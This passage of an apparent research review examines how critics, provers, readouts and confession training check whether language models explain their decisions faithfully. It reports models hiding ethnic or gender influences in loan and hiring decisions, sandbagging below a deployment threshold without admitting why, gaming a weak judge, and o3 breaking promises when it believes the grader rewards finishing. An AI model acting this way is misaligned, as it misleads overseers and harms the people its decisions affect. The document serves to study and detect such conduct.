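With 120 flips one way and 80 the other, the test statistic is 8, and chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 200 tries. That would be convincing if the search had tested only one factor, but a search that tested 100 factors that made no difference would have a better than one in three chance of finding at least one such result. The search therefore divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of factors, which for 100 factors raises the required value from about 4 to about 12.

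Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They reported 52 hidden influences, though many overlap, since the search tested gender in hiring in six slightly different ways. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every result about gender favoured women, and every result about race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The search also found influences that similar earlier studies had not tested for. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that didn't require Spanish, and two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

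In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the form described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, citing possible fraud because janitors typically earn $25,000 to $40,000. When the form described him as African American, the model approved him and described the income as strong. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for the minority version, and the model's explanations cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. A text-only critic would probably accept the rejection, because the income is suspicious. It would need the other version of the form to detect that the model raised this suspicion selectively.

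However, the explainers mentioned most of the influences that the search tested. On the loan task, 99 factors significantly changed QwQ-32B's decisions, and the search dropped 96 of them because the model cited them. This result is more encouraging than those of the hint experiments, but the standard is lenient, since a factor counts as cited even if the model omits it in two thirds of the cases where the decision flipped.

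### How often the search is wrong

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to favour or disfavour applicants on each of 20 factors, and either to hide the bias or to state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and didn't wrongly flag any of the 40 open ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini, the model that looks for citations, classified the factor as cited by the explainer. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 responses, and it erred more often by reporting citations that weren't there than by missing real ones. Errors of the first kind cause the search to miss biases, not to report false ones.

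These figures overstate how well the search works. The model had instructions to *always* approve one group and reject the other, which is much easier to detect than a bias of 3 percentage points. The check also included no factors without influence, so the zero doesn't measure how often the search would flag one by mistake. The strict statistical threshold is what protects against such false alarms.

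A third of the 52 results have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, but this is weak grounds for dismissing them as chance, because the intervals are evidently too wide. They come from a formula for two unrelated groups, and here each application appears in both groups. For the religion result, the interval runs from 0.4 to 7 points, almost reaching zero, while the test on matched pairs puts the odds of a chance result below one in a million.

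A more serious problem is that an edit can change more than intended. "Fluent in Spanish" adds a skill to a CV, but it also hints at the applicant's background. Arcuschin and colleagues tried other languages on four models, with 200 CVs each. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2 points. This suggests the models responded partly to ethnicity, but none of these differences passed the strict threshold. A critic can therefore show that a sentence changed the decisions but still give the wrong reason.

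The search is also limited to factors that o3 proposes, and it doesn't find the same ones every time. In five runs on one model, it found a gender bias each time but an ethnicity bias only twice. It measures a tendency over thousands of applications, so someone who was refused a loan would still need their own form rerun many times to learn whether the tendency had affected them.

### Checking a description against feature scores

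Reruns are unnecessary when an existing record can settle a claim. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the record lists the influences on a decision. A conventional program predicts, for example, whether someone earns more than the median income. A standard method then scores how much each input, such as working hours or occupation, contributes to the program's predictions. One language model turns these scores into prose for ordinary readers. A second, the verifier, reads the scores and the prose, then accepts the prose or rejects it with a reason.

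In one example, the explanation ranked working hours as the second most important input, although the scores ranked them first, and it did not mention race. The verifier reported both errors. A text-only critic has no way to notice that race is missing, but the verifier has the list of scores and only has to compare the explanation with it.

Mermigkis and colleagues used five kinds of scores, for predictions about incomes, images, film reviews, diamond prices and wine, and labelled the explanations by hand. In the best pairing, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b wrote 940 explanations, of which 209 were faulty, and Alibaba's qwen3:30b checked them. By the counts in the paper's results table, the verifier rejected 182 of the faulty explanations, or 87 per cent. The text gives 164, which doesn't fit the table. The verifier also wrongly rejected 18 of the 731 sound explanations, a false alarm rate of 2.5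 per cent. Of the explanations it accepted, 3.6 per cent were faulty, down from 22 per cent before checking.

For comparison, o4-mini wrongly flagged 40 per cent of sound solutions when it read whole mathematical arguments without a record to check them against. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. A critic can also fail to use a record it has. When deepseek-r1:14b checked the same 940 explanations against the same scores, it rejected 9 of the 209 faulty ones.

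The system sends rejected explanations back for rewriting, up to ten times. In a test on 65 faulty explanations, the verifier eventually accepted 63 or 64, depending on the pairing. Some of the accepted versions may still be faulty, since Mermigkis and colleagues don't report checking them by hand. Each extra attempt gives a bad explanation another chance to pass. The best verifier accepts about 13 per cent of faulty explanations. At that rate, if each check were independent and the writer never fixed anything, about three quarters would get through within ten attempts. Real repairs probably account for most of the acceptances, since the best pairing needed only one or two rounds in about 75 per cent of cases.

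Even a perfect verifier would only ensure that an explanation matches the scores. Most of the scoring methods estimate what drove the prediction program's output, so an explanation can match the scores and still be wrong about the program.

### Checking each claim with a program

A simple program can do part of this comparison more predictably than a language model. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested such a program on credit card advice. An optimiser picks one to three cards to suit a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. Along with its prose, the model fills in a form for each claim, which states the type of claim and the evidence, names and numbers it relies on. The program checks four things:

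- the cited evidence exists in the optimiser's output;
- the names appear in that output;
- the numbers appear there, digit for digit;
- the evidence is of the right kind, so that a claim that a card's fee is worth paying has to cite the break-even calculation.

In one illustrative example, a model generates the claim that a Citi card beats Amex Gold by $691.60 on restaurant spending. The number is in the record, but Amex Gold isn't among the permitted names, so the program rejects the claim and sends the error back to the model. The model can revise its claims once, and the user sees only the claims that pass.

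Gupta had three models explain 150 choices each.

| Model | Claims that passed, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

A true claim can fail these checks, so the low pass rates don't show that the models made up half or more of their claims. After repair, at least 97 per cent of each model's failing claims had broken the rule about the kind of evidence, which a true claim breaks if the model files it under the wrong type. The program also rejected 2400.0 where the record had 2400.00. In a sample of 25 claims, three human readers unanimously accepted four that the program had rejected mainly because of such differences in format.

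Repair achieved little. Llama's pass rate rose slightly, possibly by chance, and both Llama's and Claude's explanations contained fewer verified claims afterwards. The table implies that Llama went from about 10.7 claims per explanation to 8.7, so it responded to the criticism largely by making fewer claims. A higher pass rate can therefore come with a less informative explanation. A second round of repair on Claude's explanations brought no clear improvement.

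The program's larger weakness is that it checks the forms but not the prose. In the same sample, the readers unanimously rejected one claim the program had passed. The claim's prose contained an unsupported phrase, but the model had left the form's fields empty, so the program had nothing to check.

A judge that could not see the record would have been a poor substitute. Gupta showed GPT-4o 150 pairs of explanations and asked which was more useful. In each pair, one explanation contained only verified claims, and the other came from a model that had seen just a summary of the result. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 83 per cent of the time. When Gupta swapped the order, it kept its choice in a third of the pairs, and in those it mostly preferred the explanation written without the full evidence.

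Both systems work because the language model is describing another system's output, so the feature scores and the optimiser's calculations exist before it writes the explanation. When a model explains its own answer, there is usually no such record to check the explanation against.

### Checking the argument by formal proof

Even without a record of what caused the model's answer, a critic can check whether an explanation supports its conclusion. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) did this with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic.

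Suppose the premise is that a woman is playing the violin, the conclusion is that she is playing an instrument, and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument". A language model translates all three into formal logic. The explanation becomes an axiom, roughly "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". The prover then tries to derive the conclusion *h* from the premise *p* and the explanation *E*. If it succeeds, the explanation is valid, written

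p ∪ E ⊨ h.

If a step fails, the system returns it to the language model, which rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to ten times. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved both the translation and the feedback. The table shows the share of explanations the prover accepted before and after rewriting, for the best model in each study. Each row covers 100 examples.

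| Task | 2024 system with GPT-4 | 2025 system with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences, one-sentence explanations | 36% → 84% | 41% → 95% |
| Multiple-choice questions, usually two sentences | 12% → 55% | 17% → 90% |
| Science questions, up to 16 sentences | 2% → 37% | 7% → 73% |

The newer system's advantage doesn't come only from a better model, since DeepSeek-V3 reached just 69, 38 and 31 per cent with the 2024 method.

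This is useful feedback, because it identifies the step where an argument fails. But the prover treats every sentence of the explanation as true. Given "all animals are mammals", it will prove that a lizard is a mammal. An explanation that contradicts itself is worse, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The 2025 system checks for contradictions by having the prover try to derive a plain falsehood. If the prover succeeds, the axioms contradict each other and the language model has to revise them.

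### Errors in the translation

The prover checks only the formal version of an explanation, so it can't detect a faulty translation. The 2025 system therefore asks a language model to check whether words like "all" and "some" were translated correctly. When Quan and colleagues removed this check, the share of explanations that DeepSeek-V3 got the prover to accept barely changed, at 96, 93 and 70 per cent. But people who inspected a sample of the translations found more of these errors than when the check was in place. The errors appeared in 16 to 38 per cent of the sampled translations, depending on the task.

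A translator can also repair a bad argument before it reaches the prover. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They altered reasoning steps that people had approved so that the steps no longer held, then had eight systems translate the original and altered versions into the language of Lean, a proof-checking program. If Lean can prove the translation of a broken step, the translator has changed the step's meaning.

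In one problem, where 3ˣ = 5, they changed a correct value of 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina had correctly allowed *x* to be any real number in the original step, but it restricted *x* to whole numbers in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections, and the ones that handled correct steps best made the most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems face a tension between preserving valid steps and preserving invalid ones. This matters because a critic is meant to find the bad steps, and if the translator fixes them, the critic approves an argument that the explainer never wrote.

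### A valid argument may not be the one the model used

Even with a perfect translation, a proof can't show how a model reached its answer. Suppose the loan model explains that the bank rejects anyone who earns less than $40,000 and that the applicant earns $38,000. If both statements are true, the rejection follows, and the prover will accept the explanation whether the model applied the rule or reacted to the applicant's age. It would also accept Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one, because that is a correct way to add 36 and 59.

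Repair guided by a prover could even make an honest explanation less faithful, because both of Quan and colleagues' systems delete sentences that the proof doesn't need. If the loan model had written "the applicant is 61" alongside the income rule, and age had influenced its decision, the systems would remove that sentence because the income rule is enough to prove the rejection. Such deletions do serve one of Quan and colleagues' aims, which was to improve explanations that people had written for existing datasets, where a shorter valid argument is better.

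### Comparing the explanation with the computation

Tracing a model's computation is the direct way to find out whether it used the method it describes. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. The model described the method taught in school, and the researchers could test that description because a model using this method would have some part that adds 6 and 9 and carries a one into the tens. The trace showed that the model used a different method.

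A loan decision would be harder to compare in this way. The explanation "The income is too low" doesn't imply any particular internal step, so the researcher would first have to decide what a decision based on income should look like inside the model. Tracing also scales poorly.

An approach that takes less compute is to train a readout, a small program that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, built readouts into the training of small language models. Each model learned to write an explanation followed by a structured claim that a program could check. At the same time, a readout had to predict the checking program's label from the activations over the explanation. They hoped this would make the explanation reflect the facts.

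In a task about computer code, the readout recovered the correct labels 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 28.6 per cent for a model without this extra training. Given a program that sorts a list, one model produced correct structured claims about the program's running time and memory use, but wrote in prose that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose gave the right running time in about 18 per cent of cases, whereas guessing among the three options would have been right in 33 per cent. A checker like Gupta's, which reads the structured claims and not the prose, would have passed the claims about the sorting program.

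Ananthula and Kumarappan partly caused the mismatch by training these models on code paired with the wrong explanations. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary models write prose that conflicts with what they have computed. It does show that a model's activations can contain correct information that doesn't appear in its text. Giving the readout 10,000 times as much weight in training left the prose as bad as before, because that part of the training adjusts the activations without rewarding the prose.

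Another of their experiments is more worrying for a critic that relies on readouts. The models read short proofs, each with an explanation of why Lean would accept or reject it. In 200 test cases, the researchers paired a correct proof with an explanation of why Lean would reject it, or a broken proof with an explanation of why Lean would accept it. In every case, a readout from the activations over the explanation matched the explanation's incorrect verdict, while a readout from the activations over the proof gave the correct one. So a critic with access to the activations can still repeat what the explanation claims if it reads them in the wrong place. A readout may also share the explainer's mistakes.

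Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. In their simplest task, Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the activations over one explanation with those from another. The model's final claim changed to match the other explanation in 73 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without the readout. In that model, the claim usually didn't depend on the explanation before it, even though the claim was correct.

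## Training models to explain themselves with a critic's score as reward

The readouts that Ananthula and Kumarappan built into training didn't improve their models' prose, because the training didn't reward the prose. A more direct method is to reward the explanation itself. The explainer writes several explanations of the same answer, a critic scores each one, and training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like the high-scoring ones.

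The faults a critic misses do more harm when its score is used as the reward. Suppose a critic catches 80 of 100 faulty explanations. If it only filters what users see, 20 faulty explanations get through. If its score is the reward, those 20 get the same reward as sound explanations, so training teaches the explainer to avoid the faults that the critic catches but not the others. Eventually most of the remaining faults may be ones that the critic can't detect, and the 80 per cent detection rate would no longer apply.

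A text-only critic also has to score the two loan models alike, so its reward can't train the model that reacted to age to say so. If that model mentions age in one of its attempts, the critic may even score that attempt lower, because age is a bad reason to refuse a loan.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty alone. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user. In response to a system message, it then writes a confession that lists the explicit and implied instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed them, and reports anything the model found uncertain or hard to judge. A judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, without an answer key. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting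 a fault. According to the ML Safety Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, the researchers applied this training 25 per cent of the time.

In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its chain of thought that exact counts are hard to ensure, then labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" regardless of its true count. In its confession, it lists the word counts as an instruction it failed to follow.

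A confession reports whether the model followed its instructions when answering, whereas a self-explanation reports why it gave that answer. The two overlap when an instruction concerns the model's reasons. If a lender tells its model to ignore age, for example, an honest confession has to report any influence age had on the answer.

The researchers used twelve evaluations, with tasks unlike those in training, to provoke misbehaviour such as scheming, cheating, ignoring instructions and making up facts. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all its answers. The share of its misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22 per cent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

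GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without this training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure.

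Results got worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately does badly. The prompt includes a warning that the company won't deploy a model that scores above 50 per cent. In most of the failures, the trained model reported submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but as explanations they are clear failures because they leave out the cause.

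### Training with a judge that can't count

The model might learn to deceive the judge of its confessions, just as it learns to deceive the judge of its answers. OpenAI tested this on tasks like the chef's letter, using the same weak model to judge both texts. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit this in its answers. The weak judge rated the answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger judge found that they were getting worse. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

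Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing how hard the two tasks are. Let *p* be the chance that the judge accepts a false denial, and *q* the chance that it accepts an honest admission. Honesty earns more reward whenever

q > p.

Even if dishonest explanations fool the judge half the time (*p* = 50 per cent), honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions. It probably will, because a model that has cheated can point to the evidence, and a judge can check one specific fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for unknown ones. It is also easier for a model to admit that its sentences aren't exactly 12 and 18 words long than to write ones that are.

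This argument is good when applied to faults that the model knows about and can demonstrate. The experiment is weaker evidence that the training itself works, because the researchers didn't repeat it with the confession reward switched off. Even without that reward, a model that learns a trick may get better at recognising it when asked.

### Faults that neither model notices

OpenAI found that confusion caused almost all failed confessions. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The researchers also found no deliberate omissions in confessions from before the training, which suggests that the training made confessions more thorough but didn't necessarily make the model more honest. The diagnosis is hard to confirm, because a confused model and a model that is hiding something can write the same report.

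If the diagnosis is right, deception is less of a concern, but faithfulness is harder to achieve because a model can't confess to something it hasn't noticed. If the judge doesn't notice it either, the model receives full reward despite the omission.

The loan decision shows how the inequality can then favour leaving out a cause. Suppose the judge sees only the text. It accepts 98 per cent of confessions that leave out age, because nothing in them looks wrong, but only 70 per cent of those that mention an influence of age, because it can't confirm that influence. Now *p* is greater than *q*, so the training teaches the model to leave age out even if it has some information about the influence. These figures are invented, but the problem is likely to arise wherever the evidence for a cause doesn't appear in the text.

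Models often seem to lack this information. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests, such as whether they gave in to pushback or misused a tool, and asked the models to predict the results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when a model saw the exact test items, but was 0.28 when the same question was asked about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. These tests cover general tendencies, and a model may know more about an answer it has just given. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on its activations from the original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, but they haven't measured how much this helps.

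They compared confessions with chains of thought by showing a monitor one or the other and having it detect various properties of the model's behaviour. The monitor often did worse with the confession when tested on whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. They don't find this surprising, since such influences aren't violations, and they warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but not to "questions we did not know to ask for". However, confessions still work when the model produces no chain of thought, which is an advantage as models come to write less reasoning.

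An admission may also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its replies, and two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent. A judge that accepts admissions too readily would reward these false confessions as well.

Trainers can avoid relying on a judge by choosing for themselves the fault the model must report. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model on simple factual questions, each followed by a question about whether its answer was true. In a typical pair of examples, the first gives the correct answer "Necrosis" to a question about cell death, followed by a truthful yes, and the second gives the wrong answer "Apoptosis", followed by a truthful no. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this training carried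 over to admitting hidden objectives. Because the trainers know whether each answer is true, the model can't earn a reward by leaving out something a judge would miss. But it learns to report that an answer is false, which is much simpler than reporting what caused the answer.

### A reward that comes from rerunning the explainer

Cheah and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for naming causes, using reruns instead of a judge model. They inserted either a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into a question, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its new answer, and a program searched the explanation for the insertion. The reward was

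r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise.

The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half of the possible reward. This keeps a model from earning full reward by repeating the whole question, insertion included, every time.

The table shows φ, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after training. The first column of results is for new questions from the two datasets the models trained on, and the second is for two other datasets.

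| Model and type of insertion | Familiar datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biased hints | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, biased hints | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large, but with random words they almost disappear on new datasets, where both final scores are close to zero. Only Qwen3-8B with biased hints did as well on new datasets as on familiar ones.

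Biased hints may be easier because they give the explainer a clue that random words don't. Each hint names a wrong option, and the explainer sees both the hint and its own final answer when it writes the explanation. It could therefore mention the teacher whenever its answer is the one the teacher favoured. This rule would often be right, but the explainer could follow it without knowing what influenced the answer, and a text-only critic could apply it just as well.

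Cheah and colleagues put more weight on another result. They write that Llama scored 0.178 on biased hints after training only on random words, and they take this as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But their results table gives 0.057 for that combination, barely above the 0.038 from before training, and lists 0.178 for the opposite case, training on hints and testing on random words. If the table is right, the evidence for an abstract rule is much weaker.

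Poor explanations can also earn the full reward. In one example, the model had to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. When the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one option, the model switched from that option to the one where Remy makes sure the directions are accurate. After training, it explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the model's answer and leaves out the inserted word's effect on it, but it earned the full reward because it contains the word. A text-only critic could easily have caught the contradiction, so combining the two kinds of check might work better than either alone.

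In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to say, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's reports and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 on familiar datasets but stayed near 0.1 on the others. These models still tended to leave the influence out when they had to explain an answer in their own words, so being able to detect an influence when asked evidently doesn't make a model mention it unprompted.

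Training can also change the decisions being explained. The researchers recorded which insertions affected the original model's answers and didn't update these records during training. By the end, an insertion marked as influential might no longer have affected the answer, so the reward could have favoured accurate explanations of an earlier version of the model. The researchers didn't measure how much the decisions changed. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a model on a record of its own behaviour, it learned to make some narrow predictions about itself, but the training also changed its behaviour, and the gains didn't carry over broadly.

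### Training on examples of faithful explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used neither a critic nor a reward. They gave two versions of Tulu-2, an open model, examples to imitate. To build an example, they masked each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

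I(w) = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text without w).

The word with the largest fall became the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". The explanation came in three styles: naming the word, masking it in the text, or replacing it so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation counts as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the model's answer in a fresh session.

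Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the larger model judged the sentiment of social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14 to 26 per cent for those that named a word and from 30 to 60 per cent for those that replaced one. Training on the correct answers to the tasks had no such effect. The scores are still low, but in the samples that Doi and colleagues checked, only 30 to 44 per cent of the examples the models learned from passed the test, because changing a single word often isn't enough to reverse an answer.

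Training in one style generally improved the others too. For example, a model that had learned to name the important word became better at masking or replacing it. Only the gains in naming words carried over reliably to new tasks, and these were small. After training on sentiment, the larger model gained 7 percentage points on inference problems and 4 on news topics.

Doi and colleagues argue that the models didn't learn a fixed trick, because they named emotional words for sentiment and words like "Iraq" or "Google" for news. This shows that the models adapted to the task, but they might still have learned which words matter to classifiers in general, since a word like "hate" would influence almost any model's judgement of sentiment. One could test for self-knowledge by training a model to name the words that influenced a different model and checking whether its scores rose just as much.

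Here too, the training changed the answers. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their table the larger model's accuracy on news topics falls from 82 to 60 per cent after it was trained to name words. If its answers also became less stable, an edit would reverse them more often, and the faithfulness score would rise even if its explanations were no better.

### Learning what the grader wants

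With all these methods, the explainer may learn to say what satisfies the critic instead of what is true. The two are hard to tell apart during training because they earn the same reward whenever the critic is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its work in training, and observing whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

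They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how a model behaves.

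Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though the tool would help it complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of users, company leaders and EU law changed little. This makes it less likely that the later model had simply become more responsive to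 documents of any kind.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had taught them to cheat on coding tests. In a test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The graders also scored the models' work rather than their explanations. But a critic whose score serves as a reward is also a grader. If a model can learn to be honest only when it believes the grader rewards honesty, it could learn to explain itself honestly only under the same condition. The critic's scores wouldn't reveal this, so the developers would have to check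 the explanations with a method that wasn't part of the reward, such as planting new causes. Chen and colleagues used a test of this kind when they found that further training on correct answers raised disclosure only modestly.

### Keeping the rewards apart

But a model's incentive to hide its reasons depends on how the reward is set up. Suppose a single score covers both a loan decision and its explanation, and the grader penalises any use of age. A model that used age then scores higher by leaving it out of the explanation. With separate rewards, as in OpenAI's confessions, an admission doesn't change the reward for the decision, and an honest one can earn an additional reward.

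This removes one motive for hiding, but the model can still learn which reports the confession judge accepts. Developers also have to maintain the separation. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their effectiveness if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours both models that behave well and models that misbehave without admitting it. So if a confession shows that a lender's model uses age, the lender can't simply penalise the confessed cases. The lender could use the confession as a lead, rerun applications with different ages to confirm the influence, and correct the decisions on that evidence.

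*Split Personality Training* separates the model's weights as well as the rewards. An add-on set of weights, called an adapter, produces the honest report and is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change the decisions it reports on, which avoids the drift seen in Cheah and colleagues' experiments. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the same weights that produce the answers.

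## Statistical studies of the errors that models share

A judge can't penalise a model for hiding a fault that neither detects. How often both miss a fault depends on how accurate they are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this mostly with factual questions, where an answer key shows which claims are false.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

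Suppose two models each judge the same list of false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates, meaning the share of these claims that each model accepts, and let s be the share that both accept. If their errors were independent, s would equal p₁p₂. The error correlation r compares the actual overlap with this product:

r = (s − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))).

Each square root is the standard deviation of a model's errors, counting an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Solving for s gives the rate of shared errors:

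s = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate two sources of shared error. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance would produce, and it shrinks as the models become more accurate. The rest of the overlap arises because the models tend to go wrong on the same claims.

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5 per cent of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds about 2 percentage points, which is the correlation multiplied by the product of the standard deviations (0.300 × 0.218 = 0.065).

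| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other model exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | none |

The weaker model exposes an error when it rejects a false claim that the better model accepts. The share of claims that both models get wrong can't exceed 5 per cent, because the better model gets no more than that wrong. So with the same two error rates, the number of false claims that both models accept can vary tenfold.

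The formula also shows that a more independent critic can increase shared errors if it is less accurate. Suppose an explainer accepts 10 per cent of false claims and its critic accepts 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.3. A developer replaces this critic with one from another company, which lowers the correlation to 0.2 but accepts 10 per cent of false claims. The share of false claims that both models accept rises from 2.5 to 2.8 per cent, because the new critic's lower accuracy outweighs its greater independence.

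### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used published results from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

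If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would agree 33 per cent of the time on Helm and 13 per cent on Hugging Face. They agreed 60 and 42 per cent of the time. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are easier to choose by mistake than others. If one option is the result of a common arithmetic error, any two models that make the error will choose it, however different they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others.

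They then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models adds to this agreement when the other features stay the same. The figures in the table are percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both models more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +13.6 | +5.0 |

A critic from another company therefore agrees with the explainer's wrong answers somewhat less often, but most of the agreement remains. The architecture figure is hard to interpret because many models on Hugging Face are adapted from the same original model, so they share learned weights and training text as well as an architecture.

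More accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong, but they can still share fewer wrong answers overall because they make fewer errors. If two models are both wrong on 30 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share a wrong answer on 15 per cent of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on 10 per cent and give the same wrong answer on 80 per cent of those, they share a wrong answer on 8 per cent of all questions. The better pair is safer overall, but agreement between its members is weaker evidence that the answer to a difficult question is right.

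Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

To measure how shared errors affect judging, the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, so any wrong answer a model shared with this judge counted as correct. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

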